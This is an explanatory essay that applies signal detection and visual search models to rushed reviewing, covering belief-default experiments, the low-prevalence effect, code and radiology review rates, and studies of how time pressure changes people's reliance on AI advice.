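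The reviewers followed this arithmetic closely. When the instructions gave a true error rate of 2%, the reviewers checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even point, they checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more they did so in every review.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of briefs contained an error, but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. It skipped checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no wrong figures remained. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes through errors. The reviewer missed errors only when it had not looked up a line that would have exposed them, so it did not become worse at recognising errors in what it checked.

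An AI that follows costs given in its instructions is poor evidence of how people behave, but it clearly shows how an optimistic belief about quality can lead to approvals without reading. Such a belief is also hard to correct. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check about 67 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. A reviewer who has stopped checking collects no such evidence and may not notice if the AI gets worse.

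### Do people believe a statement before they doubt it?

The explanations so far treat approval as a reasonable response to the reviewer's expectations and the consequences of errors. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argued for a more basic cause. Following the philosopher Spinoza, they proposed that understanding a statement involves accepting it as true, and that rejecting it is a separate second step that takes time and effort. Descartes, by contrast, held that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to accept or reject it. If Spinoza is right, a person who runs out of time is left believing what they read, even if they had no reason to expect it to be true.

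In their first experiment, 35 students read made-up definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The word "true" or "false" usually appeared afterwards. In some trials, a tone sounded less than a second later and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of false definitions when they had not been interrupted and 35% when they had. For true definitions, the figures were 55% and 58%.

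The second experiment used smiling faces, which the researchers described as expressing real or false happiness. An interruption reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35%, but again did not reduce it for true ones. The result was the same whether the students learned that a smile was false before or after seeing it. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot prepare themselves to disbelieve something.

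The third experiment is the closest to a rushed review. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged whether statements about glarks were true. They had speed-read some of the statements about ten seconds earlier. Speed-reading lowered their accuracy on false statements from 83.1% to 75.5%, but raised their accuracy on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9%.

If false statements are treated as the bad items, these averages give a d′ of about 2.3 without speed-reading and 2.4 with it, while c rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. Speed-reading therefore made the students readier to say "true" but no worse at telling true statements from false ones. Familiarity with the statements could have had the same effect. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that students who had properly judged a false statement the first time were more accurate the second time, so seeing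 a statement before did not in itself make them less accurate.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) extended the work to judgements with consequences. In two experiments, people read a mix of true and false details about a criminal defendant, and some did a distracting task at the same time. In a third, people read false information about a college student, some under time pressure. Distraction and time pressure led people to believe the false information and to use it when recommending a sentence for the defendant or saying how much they liked the student.

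According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a blog post about the sentencing work, undistracted readers recommended sentences of 7.03 years when the false details made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they made it seem less serious. Distracted readers recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the details made the crime seem worse as when they made it seem less serious.

### Why critics attribute the effect to guessing

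A person who cannot remember whether a statement was true has to guess, and may guess "true" because most statements are. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection. In the first experiment, when students mistook a new definition for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true. They were also no slower to answer when they wrongly called an interrupted false definition true, although guessing might be expected to slow them down. These checks are reasonable, but they do not measure memory and guessing separately.

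Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, did measure them separately. Their 208 participants saw 60 claims about fictitious products, most with a "true" or "false" badge. One group saw 36 "true" badges and 12 "false" ones, and the other group saw the reverse. If people mark only false claims in memory, as Spinoza's account implies, they should remember the "false" badges better than the "true" ones. But both groups remembered the two kinds about equally well.

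Their guesses, however, depended on what they had come to expect. When participants recognised a claim but could not remember its badge, and guessed that it had had one, they guessed "true" 66% of the time in the mostly true group and 26% of the time in the mostly false group. This supports the idea that the default answer comes from expectations. The experiment did not interrupt or hurry anyone, so it is weaker evidence about what happens under time pressure. Nadarevic and Bell do cite earlier experiments that controlled for guessing, some of which also distracted participants, and most of these found equally good memory for truth and falsity.

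Forcing people to choose can also make indecision look like belief. Street and Richardson (2015) found that people leaned towards "true" when they could only answer "true" or "false", but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, argue that people under mental load have not made up their minds and are guessing when they have to answer. A reviewer who can only approve or reject is in the same position, so an approval may not mean that the reviewer believes the output is good.

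The original materials may also have made disbelief unusually difficult, because no participant could know anything about glarks or the word "twyrin". *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) found that people who had relevant knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even while doing another task. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example of "soft soap is edible", which people easily recognise as false while distracted. It also notes that some statements are informative when false. A person who learns that "Amy is liberal" is false can remember that Amy is conservative, but learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells them little.

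Some recent work still favours Gilbert's view. In three experiments, *Illusory implications* found that seeing a statement in passing changed people's beliefs about what followed from it. For example, reading that the Tour de France had been held every year since 1903 made people more likely to believe that it continued during the world wars. Familiarity does not easily explain this, because other statements made their implications seem less likely. However, readers who expect most statements to be true could react the same way. *Processing of veracity cues* found that people misremembered false information as true more often than the reverse, but it describes its results as only partly consistent with Gilbert's account.

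The two accounts predict different effects of haste on a reviewer when most outputs are bad. If people automatically believe what they read, haste should still lead to more approvals, but if they fall back on their expectations, it should lead to more rejections. Nadarevic and Bell's guessing results support the second prediction, as does Sultan and colleagues' finding that people judging headlines leaned towards "false" about as much when hurried as when not. Automatic belief may still matter when a reviewer knows nothing about the subject, but it is not needed to explain why reviewers approve by default, and it is probably not the main reason.

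### Who benefits from approval by default

Approving by default can be the best policy for everyone affected. In the example where misses cost five times as much as false alarms, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 should approve almost everything. If an employer insisted on a neutral criterion instead, the reviewer would catch 60% of the bad outputs but reject 40% of the good ones, and the cost per 1,000 outputs would rise from about 250 units to about 480.

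The same behaviour is harmful when it saves the reviewer effort but leaves other people to deal with the errors, as often happens in Lijo's model. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of those minutes are the reviewer's. A full check that takes 27 minutes and finds every error saves the group time on average if more than 4.5% of outputs contain an error, but it saves the reviewer time only if more than 45% do.

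If the actual error rate is 10%, approving an output without reading it loses an average of 60 minutes, 6 of which are the reviewer's. By skipping the check, the reviewer saves 21 minutes and everyone else loses 54. This can happen even if the reviewer isn't hurried, gullible or mistaken about the error rate.

Reviewers who do read the outputs can approve too readily for the same reason. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, d′ is 1.5, and a miss harms the people affected five times as much as a false alarm. The best criterion for those people would catch 44% of the bad outputs, but a reviewer who is affected equally by both errors would catch only 11%. A reviewer who is blamed for every missed fault but never hears about delays may reject far too many outputs.

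A high approval rate in the field could reflect either a helpful or a harmful default. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to estimate the reviewer's d′ and c, then compare c with the best criterion, calculated from the harm that errors cause to everyone affected. If the two are close, the reviewer's leniency is appropriate and any problem is low sensitivity. If c is much higher, the reviewer is approving outputs that the available evidence was strong enough to reject.

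## What happens when reviewing means searching for a flaw?

In the models so far, a reviewer weighs evidence for two answers, but many reviews are closer to a search. A programmer searches a code change for bugs, and a radiologist searches a scan for tumours. Finding one flaw is enough for the reviewer to reject the output. No single finding can show that the output is good, so the reviewer approves it only after giving up the search.

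Models of visual search have the same structure. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) explains that a person in these models answers "absent" if they reach a "quitting threshold", the point at which they give up, before finding the target. An unfinished search for a flaw therefore ends in approval, even if the reviewer has no bias towards approving.

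### A model of searching and stopping

Suppose that each bad output contains one fault, and that a reviewer who has not yet found it has the same chance of finding it at every moment, at a rate of λ per minute. The chance that the fault is still hidden after T minutes is exp(−λT), so

hit rate = 1 − exp(−λT)

If λ is 0.5, the reviewer needs two minutes on average to find a fault, and each minute of searching uncovers 39% of the remaining faults. The table assumes that 5% of outputs are bad and that the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good outputs however long the search lasts.

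| Search time (minutes) | Bad outputs rejected | d′ | c | Approved overall | Bad outputs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 4.0 | −0.1 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 86% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 93% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 63% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 94% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 95% | 3.2% |

Cutting the search from four minutes to one lowers the hit rate from 86% to 39%. Sensitivity falls from 3.0 to 1.6, and c rises from 0.4 to 1.1. The reviewer still finds faults as quickly and has the same attitude to approving, but stops sooner. An evaluator might mistake this for a loss of skill and a greater willingness to approve. The approval rate hardly changes, because most outputs are good, but the share of bad outputs among those approved more than quadruples.

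Unlike an unbiased reviewer who lowers the boundary, a reviewer who cuts a search short makes more misses but no more false alarms.

The fixed false-alarm rate is realistic for simple searches. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, which simulates people looking for a target on a screen, notes that false-alarm rates in the data are low and very stable. In its model, false alarms are slips in which people give the opposite of the answer they intended. Code review may be different, because a reviewer can mistake a sound passage for a bug, and has more chances to do so the more passages they read. If false alarms build up steadily and reach 3% after four minutes, a one-minute search produces only 0.8%. Sensitivity then falls less than with a fixed rate, to about 2.2, but c rises more, to about 1.35.

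A hurried reviewer would also gain less from being stricter under the search model than under the standard bell-curve assumptions. Under those assumptions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 who moved to a neutral criterion would catch 79% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 21% of good ones. In the search model, a reviewer who stops after one minute doesn't have even a faint suspicion about faults they haven't reached. To reject 21% of good outputs, they would have to reject at random some of the outputs in which they found nothing, and they would catch only 51% of the bad ones.

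A reviewer can also reach a fault without recognising it. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes baggage screening with Spitz and Drury's "two-component model", in which a search is followed by a decision. If a reviewer recognises only 90% of the faults they reach, the hit rate becomes 0.9 × (1 − exp(−λT)), and no amount of time raises it above 90%.

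Experiments in *Errors in visual search* suggest that both components matter. When targets were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, so more time and attention would probably reduce them. When targets were hard to see, people missed more of them consistently. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before concluding that it shows no lesion. But only 24–36% of missed lesions were in unsearched areas, so stopping too soon is a substantial cause of misses in mammography, but probably not the main one.

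### Why people miss rare targets

*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* explains that deciding when to stop means weighing the time saved against the risk of missing something. That risk depends on the base rate. Suppose the reviewer with a λ of 0.5 stops when the chance that an output still has an undetected fault falls to 1%. If half of the outputs are bad, this takes about 9 minutes and the reviewer catches 99% of the bad ones. At a base rate of 5%, it takes 3.3 minutes and the reviewer catches 81%, and at 2%, it takes 1.4 minutes and the reviewer catches half.

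Experiments show the same tendency, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that after many correct "absent" answers, people stop searching sooner, often before they have had time to find a target.

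In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected instead that people often saw the rare targets, but had got so used to pressing the "absent" key that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among 3 to 18 blurred grey pictures of other objects. Half of the participants could press another key during the next display to reverse their last answer. Nobody received feedback, so participants could correct only the mistakes they noticed themselves.

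Each person saw 200 displays with a 50% base rate, 200 with a 10% base rate and 1,000 with a 2% base rate.

| Base rate | Misses, no correction key | Misses, before corrections | Misses, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the 2% base rate, participants with the correction key reversed almost two thirds of their own misses. Response times in the other group also suggest that people knew about some of their mistakes. They answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before, although they had not been told about the miss.

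Fleck and Mitroff went somewhat too far in concluding that the base rate has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. The remaining difference, between 4% and 10%, was not statistically significant, but only ten people had the correction key, and each saw only 20 targets at the lowest base rate. An experiment that small could easily fail to detect a real effect of that size.

These slips also depend on working quickly. Participants took less than 3 seconds per display on average, whereas Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A reviewer who decides on a prompt every few seconds might often approve by reflex, but one who reads each output for several minutes probably would not.

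### Two separate criteria

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people miss rare targets because they give frequent answers quickly and carelessly. In their simulated baggage search, 98% of the bags contained a target, so "present" was the frequent answer. People did not give it unusually fast, but they made more false alarms and took much longer to give the rare "absent" answer. Haste in giving the common answer therefore cannot fully explain why people miss rare targets.

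In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert made the base rate rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time to answer "absent" changed with the base rate, but d′ and the time to answer "present" did not.

They concluded that the base rate affects both the criterion for judging each item the searcher looks at and the threshold for quitting the search. For a code reviewer, the criterion would be how suspicious a line must look to count as a bug, and the quitting threshold would be how long to keep reading without finding one. When bugs are rare, a reviewer may both stop sooner and dismiss more of the suspicious lines they do read.

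Fleck and Mitroff's results fit this account better than one in which people only quit sooner. In the group without the correction key, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% at the 50% base rate to 0.22% at 10% and 0.06% at 2%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three base rates, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. If people had only quit sooner, with a fixed false-alarm rate, d′ would have fallen. But the calculation is fragile because these percentages represent only about 17 false alarms in total.

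A luggage-screening game provides further evidence that early quitting is not the only cause. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players cannot know before searching which item a bag contains, so a general habit of stopping early should affect rare and common items alike. They seem to have searched less for the items they seldom saw, although they also had less practice at recognising them.

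Recent studies propose other causes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to how much evidence searchers need before responding to an item, rather than to early quitting. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared base rates of 10% and 50% in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If reviewers' minds wander in the same way, a reviewer logged as spending four minutes on an output may have searched for much less than that.

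That could help explain why making people slow down has not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed fairly high. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among several failed attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that participants may have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by having to watch their own speed. In the search model, a compulsory delay helps only if the reviewer spends it searching.

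How strongly the effect applies to professionals is less certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are all susceptible, but Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of the base rate on accuracy. Working conditions may make the problem worse because, as Becker and colleagues point out, people searching in the real world may know only about the targets they find.

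### Reading scans at twice the speed

A small radiology experiment is the most direct test of faster searching by professionals. *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015) is an interview with its lead researcher, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya. She and her colleagues sorted 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis into four levels of difficulty. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed.

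The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, a rise from 10% to about 27%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), and four of the five radiologists did worse at double speed.

The search model gives a rough prediction for this experiment. Halving the search time changes the miss rate from exp(−λT) to exp(−λT/2), the square root of the original rate. If every scan contained one major finding, the miss rate should rise from 10% to 32%, or 19 misses. If only half of the scans contained one, misses should rise from 6 in 30 findings to about 13. The actual number, 16, falls between the two. The result is compatible with the search model, but also with many other models, because the numbers are small and the number of findings is unknown.

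The design leaves other uncertainties. The radiologists read different scans at the two speeds, so small differences in difficulty could have affected the comparison. They also read at an imposed pace, which may be more harmful than a fast pace they had chosen and practised. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with scans closer to an ordinary workload. Above all, counting misses does not show whether the hurried radiologists also raised fewer false alarms, so their item criterion may have changed as well as their search time.

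Evidence from routine work suggests a weaker relationship. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 CT scans of the bowel. Radiologists who spent longer on the scans they eventually called normal found slightly more polyps (growths in the bowel) overall (p = 0.028). Each 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. The radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on a normal scan, so many of them may already have been searching long enough that extra time would add little.

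In the same data, the share of reported polyps that later tests confirmed had no clear relationship to reading time. If slower radiologists found more real polyps while that share stayed the same, they must also have reported more false ones. That would fit the version of the model in which false alarms build up during the search, but the effects are too small to confirm this. The radiologists also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful in other ways.

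A two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that reporting speed contributed less to errors than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). But radiologists spend less time on easy scans than on difficult ones, so fast readings in hospital records may look safe even if haste causes errors. Sokolovskaya's experiment avoids this problem by assigning the reading speed, though its sample is much smaller.

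### How fast can someone review code?

Software engineers measure reviewing speed in lines of code per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record their own work and review it before testing. At the recommended rate of 200 lines per hour or less, reviewers found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. The review rate still mattered after they accounted for the developer's ability and other features of the process.

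An earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), shows how much difference the rate made in similar data. Paulk analysed C and C++ programs separately. The figures below exclude statistical outliers.

| Type of review | Defects found, faster than 200 lines per hour | Defects found, 200 lines per hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code, C | 42% | 53% |
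| Code, C++ | 44% | 55% |
| Design, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design, C++ | 50% | 60% (difference not significant) |

Each extra hour of code review per thousand lines was associated with a rise of about 2 to 4 percentage points in the share of defects found, after adjusting for ability, program size and coding time. Paulk found no clear cutoff at which slower reviews suddenly became better. The search model also predicts a smooth curve, but the data are too scattered to confirm its shape. Keeping to the recommended rate explained only 2–3% of the variation in how many defects a code review found. Many reviews found either all of the defects or none, which is likely when a short program contains only a few.

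The programmers chose their own pace, so slow reviewing may have coincided with other good habits. Practice may also be a confound. Most students in the training course exceeded the recommended rate at first, so the slower reviews may come disproportionately from later assignments, when students had more experience. The percentages probably also overstate the hit rates, because defects that nobody found could not be counted as misses.

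## Do people follow AI advice more when they are rushed?

A reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation before studying the case has a default answer. If the reviewer knows that the AI is right 70% of the time, the recommendation has the same effect as a queue in which 70% of outputs are good. It moves the best starting point towards accepting the recommendation, and lowering the boundary then makes acceptance much more likely. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts that rushed people will follow advice more often if they see it first. People who have already formed their own view may fall back on that instead.

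Experiments that vary how much time people have give this prediction some support. But few of them can show whether rushed people become more inclined to accept the AI's advice or worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate scores

Following advice is a form of approval, so wrong advice counts as the bad item. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. Calculating d′ and c requires the rates of both.

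In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured only how people responded to bad advice. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens using rules that linked symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best of five medicines 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien.

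Among people who saw the recommendation before answering, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. The share of wrong or inferior recommendations they agreed with rose from 41% to 59%. The table shows two ways this increase could have happened, assuming that unhurried people followed 85% of the good recommendations.

| Case | Bad advice followed | Good advice followed | d′ | c |
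|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timers | 41% | 85% | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| Timers, if only the criterion shifts | 59% | 93% | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Timers, if only sensitivity falls | 59% | 72% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Average accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, on a scale that gave half a point for an inferior medicine. A criterion shift seems the likelier explanation, because accuracy would probably have fallen further if people had begun to reject much more of the good advice. Some of the extra agreement may also be coincidence. People without AI help became much less accurate under the timers (0.51 instead of 0.66), and someone who makes more mistakes will sometimes make the same one as the AI.

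Scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately can reveal effects that the overall rate of agreement hides. In an experiment that did not vary time, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation of it. People followed the predictions more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation, but their accuracy did not improve. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, so people who saw these explanations were less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

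### Advice before or after a first judgement

Another group in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment answered each puzzle alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Under the timers, their agreement with bad advice rose from 36% to 44%, a much smaller rise than in the group that saw the advice first. They also took longer, 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

The first experiment, with 159 people, found a weaker effect. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Agreement with bad advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. People who had completed a timed block kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so some of the untimed work was also hurried. If the same happens in workplaces, reviewers who are used to rushing may not slow down when the time pressure ends.

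In a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues, people always made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers varied how long people had to make the first judgement and how long they had to reconsider it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time for the first judgement did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. The effect also depended on the task.

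*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares this result with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start. When they had more time, they moved further from wrong predictions. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first. In the drift-diffusion model, the first answer sets the starting point, and when people decide quickly, the evidence has little time to move the total away from it.

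The comparison is inexact because Rastogi's result concerns wrong predictions, while Cao's concerns advice in general. By sticking to their own answers, rushed people in Cao's experiment may have avoided some of the AI's errors but also ignored some good advice.

Mastrianni and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 35 medical professionals decided whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions with AI recommendations and a summary of the patient's information than with no AI support. All participants had limited time, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure made them rely more on the AI.

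The order of advice and judgement also mattered in two luggage-screening experiments reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure reduced the performance of people working without an automated aid. It reduced performance just as much when the aid gave its verdict before the inspection, but not when the verdict came afterwards. Overall performance combines responses to right and wrong verdicts, so these results do not show whether rushed people accepted more of the aid's errors.

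### Good results from uncritical use

Following advice more often improves results if the advice is usually right. In a simulated drone task reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people under time pressure depended more on an automated aid that helped them detect targets. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar 2009 finding by Rice and Keller. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

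Neither of the luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey found such a benefit. In their later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people looked for target letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with a highly reliable aid. People with the aid also searched less of the image, which suggests they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Their sensitivity was always below that of the aid alone.

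The sensitivity in that study measures how well the person and the aid together distinguish images with targets from images without, not how well the person distinguishes the aid's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Someone who accepts every verdict of an aid that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, however rushed they are, but will never catch an error. If the review is meant to catch the AI's errors, steady team performance doesn't show that it does.

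Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) report both sensitivity and criterion in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Their 45 participants had 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray for a gun or knife, uncovering the image piece by piece with the mouse. In half the trials, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. The signal is a bag with a weapon, so clearing a bag counts as approval.

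People with 5 seconds had a sensitivity of 1.96, compared with 2.81 for people with 10. Their criterion was −0.05 instead of −0.24, so they leaned less towards reporting a weapon. Their miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and their false-alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. In bags without a weapon, they gave up after searching less of the image, as the search model predicts.

Part of the criterion shift may come from the scoring, since a bag counted as clear if the screener ran out of time. Suppose a screener stops 90% of dangerous bags and 17% of harmless ones, which gives a c of −0.16. If the screener runs out of time on 5% of each kind and those bags count as clear, the rates fall to 85.5% and 16.2%, and c rises to −0.04 even though the screener's judgement is the same. Any review system that approves an item when nobody responds in time would have the same effect.

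The aid did not change the effect of time pressure on sensitivity or on the criterion. It did make people more inclined to report a weapon, probably because it raised eight false alarms in each block of 60 bags and missed only one weapon. Rieger and colleagues analysed the decisions by whether the bag contained a weapon, not by whether the aid was right. The aid missed only two weapons per person, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether rushed people were more likely to let those weapons through.

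### Faces seen for two seconds

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) scored right and wrong advice separately. In the experiment, 129 people saw 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They first decided alone whether the two photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Neither answer had a time limit.

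The system's verdicts raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, and the improvement was larger with 2 seconds of viewing than with 10. People also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after 10 (14.8%). But Hua and colleagues point out that people who had seen the faces only briefly made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch.

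In the published averages, people's first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about 49% of the time after 2 seconds and 46% after 10. By this estimate, most of the extra switching under time pressure came from more frequent disagreement, and only a small part from a greater readiness to give in.

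On the pairs the system got wrong, its verdicts reduced the share of correct answers by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing and by 31% after 10, relative to people's first answers. This fits the idea that rushed people accept more errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two of these pairs at each viewing time, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

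Combining the three viewing times gives a clearer view of what the advice itself did. These figures are rough estimates from the published averages.

| | Differed from wrong verdicts (hits) | Differed from right verdicts (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before the verdict | 45% | 33% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Final answer | 27% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Seeing the verdict made people much more likely to agree with it, but hardly any better at recognising when it was wrong. The low d′ may partly reflect how the researchers chose the errors. They used the pairs that a real recognition system had scored closest to its cutoff, and people may have found those pairs difficult too.

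Relying more on the system was still sensible overall, because someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 92.3% of the time, compared with the 79% that people achieved. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, found a similar pattern but no significant effects.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The best evidence from professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

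Rosbach and colleagues measured the weight of the advice on a scale from 0 (the expert's estimate did not move) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's figure). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a statistical model that predicted the expert's final estimate from their earlier estimate and the AI's, the AI's estimate also had more weight under time pressure (0.48, compared with 0.41 without it).

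Some of this increase may not reflect reliance on the AI. The score counts any difference between an expert's two estimates as a response to the AI, even if the expert would have changed their estimate without its advice. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more, which would raise the score slightly even if the experts ignored the AI.

The average weight also doesn't distinguish between good and bad advice. To separate them, Rosbach and colleagues used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires. They counted a harmful switch when an expert was on the correct side of the cutoff without the AI but followed its advice to the wrong side. There were 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates (7%) with the countdown, and 19 in 280 without it. This rate understates how often the experts accepted harmful advice when they had the chance, because it is out of all estimates, not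 only those in which the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

The errors in these cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the problem more severe but not more frequent. But the errors varied so widely that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 could easily have arisen by chance.

The AI also led to 29 helpful switches, but the researchers do not report them separately by time pressure, so we cannot calculate how d′ and c changed. The advice reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2 with the countdown, and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. An expert whose own estimate is less reliable under time pressure has good reason to give more weight to a second opinion.

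More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The countdown differs from the usual time pressure in pathology, which comes mostly from the number of cases waiting.

### Do recommendations lower the evidence people require?

Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment suggests that the form of AI advice may change people's criterion even when nobody is rushing them. The 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, each using one of five randomly assigned designs. Four designs included help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and three of those included a recommendation.

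Benk and Miller treat the presence of a theme as the signal. Accepting that a theme is present is the closest match to approving an output, so a set without the theme is the bad item. Recoding the results this way reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged. The table gives the recoded estimates, so a higher c means that people required less evidence to accept a theme.

| What people saw | Estimated c | Change from no AI |
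|---|---|---|
| No AI help | −1.16 | – |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −1.07 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Recommendation | −0.97 | +0.19 |
| Recommendation with other interpretations to explore | −0.95 | +0.21 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.82 | +0.34 |

All three designs with a recommendation made people more willing to accept a theme. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change in the kinds of errors people made.

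People in every group still leaned towards answering that the theme was absent, but the recommendations weakened this lean and moved people closer to a neutral criterion. Benk and Miller call the effect a "hidden bias". Whether the shift is a change for the worse depends on how common the themes are and which error does more harm.

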